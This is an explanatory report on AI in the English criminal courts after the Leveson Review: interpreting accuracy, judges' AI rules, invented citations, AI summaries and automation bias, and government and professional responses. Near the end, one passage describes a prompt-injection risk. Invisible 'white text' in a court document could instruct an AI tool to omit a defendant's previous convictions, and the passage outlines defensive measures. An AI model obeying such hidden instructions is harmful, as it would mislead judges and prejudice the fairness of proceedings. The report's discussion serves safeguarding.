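| English to Romanian, consecutive | A defendant or witness hearing a question | 8.9 | 3.8 | 91.1% |
| Romanian to English, consecutive | A judge or jury hearing the answer | 12.4 | 7.6 | 87.6% |

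These percentages are much higher than the WHO's mainly because they measure something different. A score of 93.6% is equivalent to one serious error every 16 words, or about one per sentence. A score of 87.6% is equivalent to one every eight words. Professional conference interpreters scored about 98% in another study, equivalent to one serious error about every 50 words, but they worked on different material, so the comparison is only rough.

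Some of the software's mistakes changed the meaning of what was said. It turned "You may read it" into "Maybe you read it". It reduced a question about what the officer said or did when the witness woke up to a question about when she woke up. It left out "Where had you been earlier that day?" It turned counsel's question about how someone came to have the bag, which can decide a theft case, into gibberish in Romanian. It also told the defendant that he was innocent until the evidence "pleases you".

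Automatic scoring can't replace human markers for checking court translations. COMET, a widely used program that predicts how people would rate a translation, gave a score of 92 to "Maybe you read it". A court pilot that relied on such scores could pass a system that mistranslates the judge's instructions.

Braun and Singureanu tested one language pair and one set-up, and the software will improve. Singureanu, an interpreter herself, has also written that she doubts machines can replace human interpreters. But anyone who knows Romanian can check the examples.

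The results offer some support for Leveson's distinction between preliminary hearings and trials. The software did best at simultaneous interpreting into the defendant's language, which is most of what a defendant needs at a short preliminary hearing. It did worst at interpreting the defendant's answers into English, which matters most at trial.

Rare languages are a bigger problem for Leveson's plan. Braun told the Lords committee that Londoners speak perhaps 300 to 400 languages and dialects, and that companies have less reason to invest in the smaller ones. Interpreters for those languages are also the hardest to find. So AI is likely to work worst in the cases where Leveson wants to use it because no interpreter is available. The 6% score, whatever it measured, is probably for one of these languages. The courts would learn very little about these cases from a pilot in Spanish and Polish.

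### Is Leveson too optimistic?

Yates thinks so, partly because Leveson expects AI to overtake human interpreters soon despite such poor scores. But low scores today don't prove his forecast wrong. Richard Susskind, who advised successive Lord Chief Justices on technology for 25 years, warned the Lords committee against "technological myopia", the mistake of judging a technology's potential by its present limits. *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025), an article in an interpreting journal, also suggests that AI may approach and sometimes surpass human performance in the short to medium term.

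However, similar forecasts have failed before. Braun reminded the committee that in 2018 the then Lord Chief Justice said courts would no longer need interpreters within a few years. Susskind himself said in 2024 that AI would not transform court interpreting within two or three years. The Counsel article quotes the Bar Council as seeing little if any prospect of AI becoming a viable alternative to a human. Leveson's forecast may be right, but his recommendations don't depend on it because he wants a pilot first.

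Yates's concern about the courts' unreliable microphones is better supported, since the Irish test found that bad sound causes more problems than accents. The risk is greater because Leveson wants most preliminary hearings to take place partly by video, so AI would often have to interpret over a link. Braun said that even human interpreters often have sound problems on links between courts and prisons. A defendant speaking into a good microphone in a prison video room might still be easier to understand than one at the back of a courtroom. A court should therefore test its video links as well as its microphones before it tries the software.

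### AI or an adjournment?

When an interpreter doesn't turn up, the first thing to try is another human interpreter by video. This widens the pool of interpreters and saves travel, although Braun has found that it is more tiring for interpreters and can lower the quality of their work. If nobody is available, the court can adjourn, use AI, or carry on without any help. Courts do sometimes carry on, which is the worst choice for the defendant.

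The choice between AI and an adjournment should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose the Romanian defendant is in custody, and the hearing is only to tell him that his trial has moved from March to May. An adjournment would mean another trip in a prison van for him and another hearing for everyone else. AI could tell him the new date with very little risk, because a screen could also show it in figures and his solicitor could go over it with an interpreter later.

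If AI software mistranslates the charge when a defendant enters his plea, he might admit to entering a house when he means to deny burgling it. He could ask to withdraw the plea, but he would have to show what he had heard. It is better to wait for a human interpreter, even though waiting adds to the backlog. The same applies to a contested bail hearing, where he could lose his freedom. Leveson's wording could allow AI interpretation at either hearing. A rule based on what the court will decide would protect defendants better than one based on the name of the hearing.

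Any court that uses AI should record both the original speech and the software's version, so that a human interpreter can check them afterwards. The Council of Europe's guidelines on court interpreting cover transparency about automated systems, documentation and review. Magistrates' courts could not allow such checks today, because they don't record their hearings. Leveson's plan to record them would therefore make AI interpreting safer as well as helping with appeals.

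Speech recognition could also help human interpreters before software can replace any of them. Braun told the committee that a live transcript lets interpreters catch words they missed on a bad line or when people talk over each other, and that early research was promising. People who speak English as a second language could also read along. A mistake in the transcript would matter less than one in an AI interpretation, because the interpreter has also heard the speaker and can ignore the error.

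## Which parts of a judge's work may AI do?

AI may help judges with paperwork and preparation, but it may not decide a case. The judges set this limit themselves. It is clear enough for verdicts and sentences but much less clear for summaries, because a judge who works from a summary sees only the facts that the software selected.

### Paperwork, preparation and decisions

Suppose the alleged burglar pleads guilty and a judge has to sentence him. Someone must answer his solicitor's email about the date and produce a record of the hearing, which is clerical work. To prepare, the judge reads the prosecution's account, the householder's statement, the man's criminal record and a probation officer's report, and looks up the sentencing guideline for burglary. Then she decides how serious the offence was, whether his remorse is real and whether he goes to prison.

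| Work | Leveson | Judges' own rules | Ministers' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, transcripts, redaction | AI for transcripts, automation for inboxes | Allowed, with checks | Building and testing tools |
| Summaries and chronologies | AI summaries for disclosure schedules, which are the work of police and prosecutors | Allowed, but judges must read the documents too | Assistants for "case analysis" |
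| Legal research | Nothing in his overview | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Assistants for research |
| Drafting a judge's reasons | Nothing in his overview | AI may not displace judicial reasoning | Not among the assistants' named tasks |
| Bail, verdict, sentence | Left to people | AI may not determine the outcome | Not among the assistants' named tasks |

Ministers want AI to do legal research and case analysis for the Crown Court, but the judges' guidance advises against using it for either.

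Some of the government's language is also less precise than the judges'. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* sets a goal for 2027 of making AI part of everyday work, "from decisions to operations". The plan covers prisons and probation as well as courts, so the "decisions" are probably those of officials, but a judge could reasonably ask for clearer wording.

### The rules judges have written

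Parliament has not passed an Act on how judges may use AI. When a peer asked what safeguards the courts had, Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, answered for the government that the "independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies". Leaving this to judges makes constitutional sense, because ministers are often parties to cases and should not tell judges how to reach decisions. But guidance is weaker than law, because a defendant can't win an appeal just by showing that the judge ignored it. He has to show that the hearing was unfair or the decision wrong.

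EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces in full the current guidance, dated 31 October 2025. The guidance applies to judges, magistrates, and the clerks, legal advisers and other staff who work for them. It lists summarising, preparing presentations and handling emails as potentially useful tasks. It does not recommend AI for legal research, because chatbots are poor at finding information that the user can't verify, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Judges must not put confidential information into a public chatbot. They are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, and they "must always read the underlying documents".

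A second document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, followed on 9 October 2026. It guides senior judges when they deal with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice over new tools. Sir Colin Birss issued it as the lead judge for AI, shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. He called the judges' approach "cautious but positive".

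The statement is stricter than the guidance in several ways. AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. The responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026).

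The Criminal Courts Improvement Group's principle that AI should "assist – not replace" covers police officers and prosecutors as well as judges. The Judiciary of England and Wales reports that the group's member agencies have also collected details of one another's AI rules. This could be a first step towards common rules.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and judges generally have to give reasons for their decisions. (Juries don't, which the European Court of Human Rights accepts if there are other safeguards.) A judge passing sentence must explain her reasons in open court and in ordinary language. The offender can then understand the reasons for the sentence, and the Court of Appeal can check whether the judge took account of something irrelevant.

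AI could make reasons less useful for this purpose. A language model can write equally fluent justifications for sending the man to prison and for giving him a community sentence. If a judge picked a result on instinct and had software justify it, her published reasons wouldn't show how she had decided. Many judges also find that writing out their reasons tests the decision, and sometimes changes it. The ban on displacing judicial reasoning ought to rule out having software supply the reasons, but the guidance lists drafting reasons neither as a useful task nor as one to avoid. A judge who asks AI to tidy the grammar of her own draft is presumably within the rules, but one who asks it to write the reasons from the result and three bullet points may not be.

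### Invented cases

The High Court's June 2025 ruling in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* showed what can go wrong with legal research. It dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a man was claiming about £89 million from a bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities his side cited did not exist. He had done the research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

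The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It warned that anyone who puts false citations before a court risks penalties up to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, noted a considerable increase in fictitious authorities during 2025, according to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*. To curb this, the claim form now requires lawyers to make a confirmation backed by a statement of truth, so a lawyer who signs it falsely faces more serious consequences.

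Lawyers made these mistakes, and their opponents or the judge had a chance to catch them. In *Ayinde* the council's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. No one checks a judge's own research in this way. If an AI tool gave a judge an invented case and she relied on it in a ruling from the bench, the losing side's lawyers might first hear of the case during the ruling, and they would have to appeal to correct the error.

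An invented case is easy to detect, because anyone can search for it in a law library or database. A wrong description of a real case is harder to detect, because the judge may recognise the name, find that the case exists and check no further. To verify the description, she has to read the relevant passage, which takes much longer.

Better tools reduce the risk of invented material. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a general-purpose reasoning model, with a legal tool that drew on a database of real sources, or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably faster on most tasks. Students using the general model produced more invented material than those working without AI, while students using the legal tool produced about the same amount as those without it. Models have improved a lot since that experiment,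 and the judges' warning about "public AI chatbots" may not hold for a specialised research tool. The people who run the courts would have to test such a tool on English criminal law to find out, because, according to the guidance, models' answers about the law are often based on American and historic material.

### Assistants for the Crown Court

Ministers are planning a specialised tool of this kind. On 9 June 2026 David Lammy, then Lord Chancellor, announced "AI legal assistants" for the Crown Court. The Ministry of Justice said they would support routine casework, "including research and case analysis", and that leading legal experts and AI developers, whom it did not name, would build them together. The announcement doesn't list what the assistants will read or produce, but case analysis would presumably mean reading the evidence and the parties' documents and producing summaries, chronologies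 or lists of disputed points.

It is unclear who will use the AI assistants. The Ministry referred to legal professionals and staff, whereas Scottish Legal News reported that judges would be given them to help prepare cases. The risk depends on the user, because a barrister who relies on a bad analysis has an opponent who wants to expose it, while a judge has nobody in that role unless she tells the lawyers what the tool produced.

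The main safeguard is that developers must test the assistants in "highly controlled environments", with clear standards for safe and ethical use, before anyone can consider them for the courts. The announcement doesn't give the standards, an accuracy target or a date for either stage.

Under the judges' later rule against web access, a model with no legal database to search has to answer a request for the leading case on burglary from what it learned in training, which is how invented citations arise. Developers would probably have to connect it to a database inside the secure system before any judge could sensibly use it for research. But the rule also makes the model less likely to leak a witness's address.

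The judges have tested AI themselves, starting with lower-risk tasks. Their pilots covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies, document analysis and plain-language writing. They also looked at how much human checking the output needed, which matters because a tool saves no time if a judge spends as long checking a chronology as she would have spent writing it. Rose quotes the judges as saying that the lessons "have shaped this statement", but reports no error rates or checking times. Those figures would help outsiders assess whether the rules are strict enough.

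### Pre-sentence reports

Whether someone goes to prison can depend on a probation officer's report. The officer interviews the offender, assesses how likely he is to reoffend or hurt someone, and usually proposes a sentence. Courts normally have to consider a report before imposing a prison or community sentence, unless they think it unnecessary. Late reports cause adjournments, so faster reports would help reduce the backlog.

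Leveson recommended "technology" for these reports, but so far the probation service is mostly using ordinary software. The Judiciary of England and Wales also mentions work to get defendants' contact details to staff faster, so they can arrange interviews sooner. This work needs no AI and may save as many days as a drafting tool would.

AI could still affect the reports if the officer uses Justice Transcribe to record and summarise the interview. If the burglar says, "I only went in because the door was open", a summary might turn this into "looks for unlocked doors", which describes a habit instead of one bad decision. If the officer copied that into her report, the judge could reasonably conclude that the burglar was likely to do it again.

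The family courts' trouble with social workers' AI notes shows why the recording matters. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) discusses research on those notes by the legal charity JUSTICE. Councils don't keep the original audio, so a social worker who gives evidence months later may struggle to tell whether the notes are right. Probation officers usually write their reports within weeks, while they can still remember the interview, but a defendant who disputes a statement in the report needs the recording just as much.

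Statistics have influenced these reports for decades. Probation officers use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which estimates the chance that someone will reoffend from facts such as age, sex and criminal record. The officer can explain what went into the score, and the defence can check those facts. A language model's description of a man as "minimising his behaviour" is much harder to check, although the court may find it more persuasive than a percentage. The defence receives a copy of the report and can object to any passage it knows or suspects is wrong. It would be better placed to do so if the report also stated which parts AI had drafted.

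### How a summary can shape a decision

English courts have long recognised that a summary of the evidence can make a trial unfair. At the end of a jury trial, the judge usually reminds the jurors of the evidence and tells them that it is their job to decide the facts. Although the jury decides the verdict, the Court of Appeal may quash a conviction if the judge's summary was badly unbalanced. Since a judge's summary can sway twelve jurors, an AI summary could probably sway a single reader.

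An AI summary for a judge would also lack some of the safeguards of a summing-up to a jury. Jurors have heard all the evidence before the judge summarises it, the lawyers are listening and can correct her, and the court records every word. A judge might read an AI summary alone, before she has seen any of the evidence, and delete it afterwards.

Suppose the burglar's solicitor asks for bail. The papers include a letter from the burglar's sister offering him a room 40 miles from the householder. An AI summary accurately covers the charge, his record and a missed court date in 2023, but leaves out the letter. The judge makes the decision herself and the software only assists her, as the rule requires. But she refuses bail because she thinks he has nowhere safe to live, and he is held in prison because the summary omitted the letter.

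His solicitor would probably mention the letter at the hearing, so oral argument is a good safeguard. It works less well when judges decide on the papers alone, or when the omitted fact is deep in a long file that the solicitor hasn't had time to read either.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

The judges' rules depend on people spotting errors in AI output. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played judges and assessed several defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. The volunteers lacked a real judge's training and experience, but the result suggests a simple precaution of reading the main documents before opening the summary.

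Training may not stop judges from accepting AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each assessed six medical cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study involved diagnostic advice for doctors, not summaries for judges, but the doctors were professionals working in their own field who had learned to evaluate AI output critically.

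However, people don't always follow a machine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge setting bail received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendations in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, measured by what defendants went on to do. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, as did a language model. This supports the judges' insistence on keeping people in charge. It also casts doubt on the idea that combining AI advice with human judgement automatically produces better decisions than either alone.

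None of these experiments tested the riskiest case for the Crown Court, in which a judge receives an AI summary that leaves something out. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with old bail or sentencing files. They would give every judge the full papers and a summary, remove one important fact from half the judges' summaries, and compare the decisions. HMCTS would learn how often judges noticed the omission, and whether those with little time to read noticed it less often.

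It would need to repeat the test as the tools improved, because people tend to check less when they rarely find anything wrong. If a share *e* of summaries contains a serious fault and judges catch a share *c* of those faults, the share of summaries with a fault that judges miss is *e* × (1 − *c*). The figures below are invented.

| Faulty summaries per 1,000 | Share that judges catch | Faults that get through |
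|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |

In this example the tool becomes five times as reliable, but the number of uncaught faults falls by only a fifth. Judges may stay more alert than the example assumes. But nobody can tell how much protection "reviewed, verified and approved" provides without measuring *c*, and a supplier's accuracy figure describes only *e*.

### Don't judges already rely on summaries?

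Other people routinely summarise material for judges. Barristers write outlines of their arguments, prosecutors summarise the facts before a sentence, and lawyers sometimes agree a chronology. Senior judges may have assistants who prepare notes on a case. Nobody regards this work as deciding the case. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, says AI should never take over judging but accepts its use for summarising large volumes of material, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

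The reply is quite persuasive. A prosecutor's summary is one-sided by design, and an AI summary might well be more balanced. A tired judge who receives 300 pages the evening before a hearing may only skim them, and an accurate summary could alert her to a document she would otherwise miss. It is unfair to compare AI with a judge who has unlimited time.

The summaries that judges already get from barristers and judicial assistants have safeguards. Everyone knows which side wrote a barrister's outline, and the other side can answer it. An assistant who leaves out an important letter can explain why, and over months the judge learns how far to trust the assistant. Most Crown Court judges have no such assistant, so an AI summary would give them something extra rather than replace an assistant's summary.

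Legal advisers in the magistrates' courts are a useful precedent for AI summaries. They tell the magistrates what the law is but, like an AI that writes a summary, don't decide the case. If they give advice in private, they must treat it as provisional, repeat the substance in open court and let both sides comment. The rule exists because their advice can influence the magistrates' decision, and the same reasoning applies to a summary by AI.

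### What real checking would take

On the problem of omissions, Birss said of AI summaries, "You can only use it if you have read the document," and called the alternative "crazy", according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK's Civil Justice Council establishes artificial intelligence-focused working group*. Reading the document first fits the guidance and would protect defendants well, if judges did it.

Birss's rule also removes much of the time saving. At two minutes a page, a 300-page file takes ten hours to read, and a ten-page summary takes another 20 minutes. A judge who follows the rule spends longer at the start, and gains only if the summary helps her find things again, write her ruling or notice something she missed. These are real benefits, especially in a trial that lasts for weeks, but they are much smaller than the benefit of not reading the file, which a busy court will be tempted to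 skip. Birss's predecessor, Sir Geoffrey Vos, was more hopeful about speed. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), he predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work, and that it would deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost. Both men could be right about different tasks, since a judge can save time on emails and transcripts without skipping any evidence.

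Judges need time to check summaries properly, and the courts have to give it to them. For instance, listing officers could schedule reading time before a long sentencing hearing instead of filling the morning with short cases. This takes up court time at first, but a judge who knows the file may finish the hearing sooner.

The software should link every statement to the page it came from. If a summary states that the man missed a court date in 2023, the judge can open the court record and see whether the prison van was late. Links help catch false statements, but they can't help with the sister's letter, because a summary has no link to something it leaves out. A list of every document, with those the summary didn't use marked, would show the judge that there was a letter she had not read about.

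The parties know what they sent, so they are best placed to notice omissions. If the court gave both sides the summary before the hearing, the burglar's solicitor could point out in one line that it left out the letter. This would add work for lawyers, who are also short of time. Sharing summaries would make most sense when they cover evidence that a judge plans to rely on. There would be very little reason to share a summary of her inbox.

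Judges don't currently have to disclose their use of AI. Their guidance says they are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Witnesses in the civil courts may soon face a stricter rule. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended requiring people to declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The difference is partly justified. A witness is supposed to give her own recollection, so AI wording can change the evidence itself, whereas a judge explains her decision in public and an appeal court can correct it. But a judge's reasons won't mention a letter she never knew about, so they won't show the appeal court that there is a mistake to correct.

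It would help if the court kept each summary a judge used, along with the software version and the documents it had processed. Judges have a fair objection to going much further. Their notes and first thoughts are private so that they can think freely, and if lawyers could demand every question a judge typed into an AI assistant, losing parties would search them for signs of bias. A workable rule might require the court to keep factual summaries and share them with the parties, but let the judge's questions about her provisional view stay private, like her notes.

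Records would also help to detect manipulation. The judges' guidance warns about "white text", which is invisible on the page but readable by software. Someone could hide an instruction in a document telling an AI tool to leave out the defendant's previous convictions. A judge who read the document on screen would see nothing odd. She might notice that the convictions were missing from the tool's output if she had also read his criminal record, and technicians could find the hidden instruction later if the court had kept the original file. Developers can block the simplest version of this by giving the model only the text that a person can see.

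## What have ministers, judges and lawyers done with the proposals?

Ministers accepted most of Leveson's recommendations in October 2026, including several on AI, but the new money they announced that day was for video links and extra court staff. Eight days earlier they had dropped their plan to try many Crown Court cases without a jury, so efficiency measures, including AI, will have to contribute more than Leveson intended.

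### AI before Leveson

The Ministry of Justice published its AI Action Plan for Justice in July 2025, the same month as Part I of the Review and more than six months before Part II. Most of the figures published since then come from the Probation Service's use of Justice Transcribe, not from the courts.

This makes it hard to tell what Leveson changed. For example, ministers had finished a trial of AI interpreting in prisons six months before he recommended a pilot in the courts. When they accept such a recommendation, they are partly agreeing to continue work they had already started. He probably made more difference to the groundwork, such as the national listing rules that the judges published five months after he asked for them.

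Ministers also want AI for reasons that have little to do with the backlog. In September 2026 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, gave City lawyers a speech that was largely about keeping England attractive for international legal business (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). She said she didn't want top firms to be using AI while the courts were "stuck in the analogue age", and that the Ministry was adopting transcription and case summary tools for judges. A tool that summarises a commercial dispute well, where well-paid lawyers on both sides keep tidy files, may do worse on a burglary file that the police put together in a hurry.

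### The February reply

David Lammy, then Lord Chancellor, gave an interim response on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after Leveson published Part II. He presented it at the Microsoft AI Tour in London, according to the Ministry of Justice, but little of it was about AI. In the written version, which UK Parliament published, he addressed only two of the AI recommendations, numbers 94 and 95, both on scheduling. He announced the pilots in Preston and Isleworth and said the government was "exploring" how data and AI could improve listing.

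He made firmer promises about staff. He agreed with recommendation 109, to add more staff to keep cases moving, and promised that every Crown Court would have specialised staff with some delegated judicial powers. He also lifted the cap on Crown Court sitting days for 2026/27 and beyond.

Two other promises could help AI indirectly. Lammy said every magistrates' court would have audio recording under the reformed system, which would give transcription software recordings to transcribe. He was also investing in better video equipment, which should improve speech recognition if it includes better microphones.

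In his statement, he gave no figure for AI in the criminal courts. He promised over £50 million to digitise the County Court and over £20 million for a new digital system in the High Court, both of which deal mainly with civil cases. He also promised £1.5 million a year for three years to support legal technology companies.

### Why the judges said so little about AI

The Judiciary of England and Wales replied on 17 July in its *Response to recommendations for the judiciary*, which answers 33 of the 180 recommendations. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, confined the reply to her responsibilities under section 7 of the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, which include training and guiding judges, deploying them, and allocating work within the courts. She said in the response that criminal justice policy is "a matter for Government and Parliament".

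By convention, judges don't comment on policy, partly because they may later have to decide whether it is lawful. Suppose the alleged burglar appeals because an AI interpreter mistranslated what was said at his plea hearing. He might doubt that his appeal would be fair if the country's most senior judge had already recommended the software.

The judges did disagree with Leveson on matters they considered theirs. He wanted judges to tell defendants what sentence to expect if they pleaded guilty, even when the defence hadn't asked. The judges refused because this might put undue pressure on some defendants to plead guilty. They declined to test a later plea hearing because they had seen no "reliable evidence" that it would produce more guilty pleas. They also weren't persuaded that longer court days would reduce the backlog.

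The judges did not answer recommendations 94 and 95, even though listing is a judicial responsibility. Elsewhere in their response, they said they were working with HMCTS on listing tools and supporting the development of "a range of new AI tools". They didn't say what evidence would persuade them to adopt one, although they had just rejected the proposal for a later plea hearing for lack of evidence. Senior judges chair all six working groups of the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, so they may have set such a test in private.

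Their October statement on AI filled part of this gap, but it covers the tools judges use themselves. It leaves open whether a judge should accept software as the only interpreter at a bail hearing, and whether prosecutors should tell the court that AI wrote a summary they rely on. Judges could settle such questions case by case, but only after someone objected, which might be after the harm was done.

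The Lady Chief Justice's revised guidance on video links, issued in July, would be a good model for AI interpreting. It sets out the usual practice for each type of hearing and lets the judge depart from it in the interests of justice. But she issued it under a specific power in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, and might need a new power to do the same for AI.

### The October response

The Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and the Attorney General replied jointly to all 180 recommendations on 12 October. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* that they accepted several on AI. The table combines these answers with those ministers gave earlier in the year, including the Home Office's July response on disclosure.

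| Use of AI | Ministers' answer | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling trials (94 and 95) | "Exploring" (February) | Pilots in Preston and Isleworth |
| Summaries for disclosure schedules (84) | Supported, with changes (July) | Phased pilots planned |
| Summaries of the initial prosecution case (86) | Accepted (July) | Pilot to be evaluated |
| Making systems easier for staff to use | Accepted (October) | Justice Transcribe in probation |
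| Helping the police process evidence | Accepted (October) | PoliceAI, the national centre |
| Improving CPS decisions | Accepted (October) | Joint procedure with the police on AI in investigations |
| Translation in court | Accepted (October) | Trial in prisons, which ended in August 2025 |
| Transcription in court | Accepted (October) | Accuracy research on Crown Court proceedings |

The Ministry of Justice announced two sums with the response, neither of them for AI. It will spend £17.4 million on Virtual Remand Hearings in at least four police force areas, so that defendants in custody can appear at their first hearing by video from the police station instead of being driven to court. It will also spend up to £5 million on the case coordinators that Lammy promised in February. PoliceAI has a far larger budget, but that covers all of its work for the police, much of which is unrelated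 to the courts.

Sackman had given AI more prominence just before the response came out. On 4 October, in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), she said ministers would soon set out how they would make the courts more efficient, and gave AI for listing as her first example. The Ministry may have promoted video hearings and coordinators instead only for publicity, but putting them first was also sensible, because the Crown Court had already piloted the coordinators and ministers had published no results from the AI listing pilots.

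Ministers may not carry out every proposal they accept. They agreed in principle to help pay for training duty solicitors, who advise people at police stations and magistrates' courts, but according to Hilborne this depends on more evidence and the next spending review. They rejected a recommendation on lawyers' pay for committals for sentence, the cases that magistrates send to the Crown Court only for sentencing. AI tools also need funding, and someone has to test them and connect them to the courts' old computer systems before they save any time.

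The response also contains measures for problems that AI can't solve. Magistrates' courts have funding for 125,800 sitting days this financial year, up from 114,000, according to *Government's Criminal Court Reforms*, which the law reform charity JUSTICE published in November. Ministers also promised more money for criminal legal aid and up to 100 criminal pupillages a year, the training places that new barristers need. The pupillages will take years to produce experienced advocates, but an AI tool that finds a free courtroom is of little use if no barrister is available for the hearing.

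### What the professions think of the AI proposals

None of the four professional bodies that replied to Leveson in February opposed AI outright. The leaders of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, wrote in *CBA Response to Sir Brian Leveson’s Review (Part 2)* (2026) that they expected to support most or all of the recommendations. They said some details, including how the courts would use AI, would need careful thought.

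The Magistrates' Association raised a more practical objection, that many magistrates lack basic IT or even a working laptop and that the history of court IT projects "is not a happy one". It urged HMCTS to get the basics right before considering AI tools, "however exciting they may be". This is good advice for tools that magistrates or their staff would use, but it is a weaker reason to delay disclosure software, which the police can run regardless of magistrates' IT.

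The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), whose members are specialist lawyers who often qualify while working, gave the strongest warning. According to Solicitors Journal's *CILEX raises concerns over court reforms*, CILEX's policy director, Simon Garrod, called AI "untested" and said it could cause "grave miscarriages of justice" without proper safeguards. He was concerned about disclosure summaries, witness statements, case file summaries and listing.

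"Untested" was too sweeping, because Hertfordshire police had tried AI for witness statements. But the independent evaluation of that trial found omissions and an invented description, which supports his underlying worry. He also feared that a listing tool could fail to list important cases. Such a mistake would be easy to miss, because a victim who has waited two years can't tell whether software is causing the delay.

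The Law Society, which represents solicitors, didn't mention AI in its first reaction, *Act now to resuscitate our criminal justice system* (2026). Its immediate past president, Richard Atkinson, called for sustained investment. He opposed legal advice by video link for people in police stations, and remote first hearings "where people's liberty is at stake". Ministers are now spending £17.4 million on remote first hearings. The Law Society's clearest disagreement with the technology programme is therefore about video, although in June it asked ministers to evaluate the Crown Court AI pilots thoroughly and publish the results.

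CILEX shares the concern about video. Garrod said that defendants and their lawyers use the time before a hearing to discuss the case, and that some defendants change their plea as a result. A video link could save a van journey, but if it cuts that conversation short, the court could lose an early guilty plea that would have helped reduce the backlog. The judges' improvement group is working on better access to these conversations for defendants in custody.

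In November, JUSTICE focused on juries and the load on magistrates. It has examined AI separately, in research on social workers' notes for the family courts.

### What happened to the jury proposals

Ministers adopted Leveson's Part I proposal for a Bench Division, a part of the Crown Court without juries, but chose a judge sitting alone instead of a judge and two magistrates. Lammy sent the government's response to Part I to Parliament's Justice Committee in December 2025 (Lammy, 2025, *Correspondence from the Rt Hon David Lammy MP*). The legislation followed on 25 February 2026, the day after Lammy's interim response to Part II. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) lists its main measures.

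The limits on juries remained in the Bill after the Commons committee stage, which ended on 28 April. The Law Gazette reported concern during that stage about how judge-only trials would affect people from ethnic minorities and white people on low incomes. Paulette Hamilton, a Labour MP, wanted a legal duty to review the effects after 12 and 36 months. MPs did not debate the Bill at its next stage until October.

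By then Alex Norris had replaced Lammy as Lord Chancellor. He was the third to deal with the Review, which Shabana Mahmood had commissioned. On 4 October he announced that he had "heard the strength of feeling" and would abandon the plan for more judge-alone trials. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reported the decision as a response to public criticism. The latest figures, then only weeks old, showed a record backlog, with almost a third of cases open for a year or longer.

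Ministers took the proposal out of the Bill on 13 October, and the Commons passed the rest that day. On 1 December the Bill reached report stage in the House of Lords, when peers debate detailed changes, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). In early December it still needed a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons would have to consider any changes the peers made.

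| | Leveson, Part I | Bill in February 2026 | After the October decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's right to insist on a jury | End it where the maximum sentence is two years or less | End it for all either-way offences | Same as February |
| Crown Court trial of either-way cases likely to get three years or less | Judge and two magistrates | Judge alone | Jury |
| Long and technical fraud trials | Judge alone | Judge alone | Judge alone |
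| Appeal from a magistrates' court | Only with permission, on a point of law | Only with permission, on the issues allowed | Same as February |

The Ministry of Justice said it was removing the "proposals to limit jury trials", but the Bill would still reduce the number of jury trials. Under Leveson's plan, the alleged burglar could still have insisted on a jury because burglary of a home carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, but the Bill would not let him. The magistrates would try him if they decided to keep his case. If they sent it to the Crown Court, he would now have a jury. Under February's version, a judge alone would have tried him there if he was likely to get three years or less.

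The Bill would also let ministers raise magistrates' maximum sentence for either-way offences from 12 months to 18 or 24, so that magistrates could keep more serious cases. JUSTICE doubts that the extra sitting days will be enough for the thousands of cases it expects to move. The Commons Justice Committee welcomed the decision on juries but warned that ministers must show they can expand the magistrates' courts enough to meet demand, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

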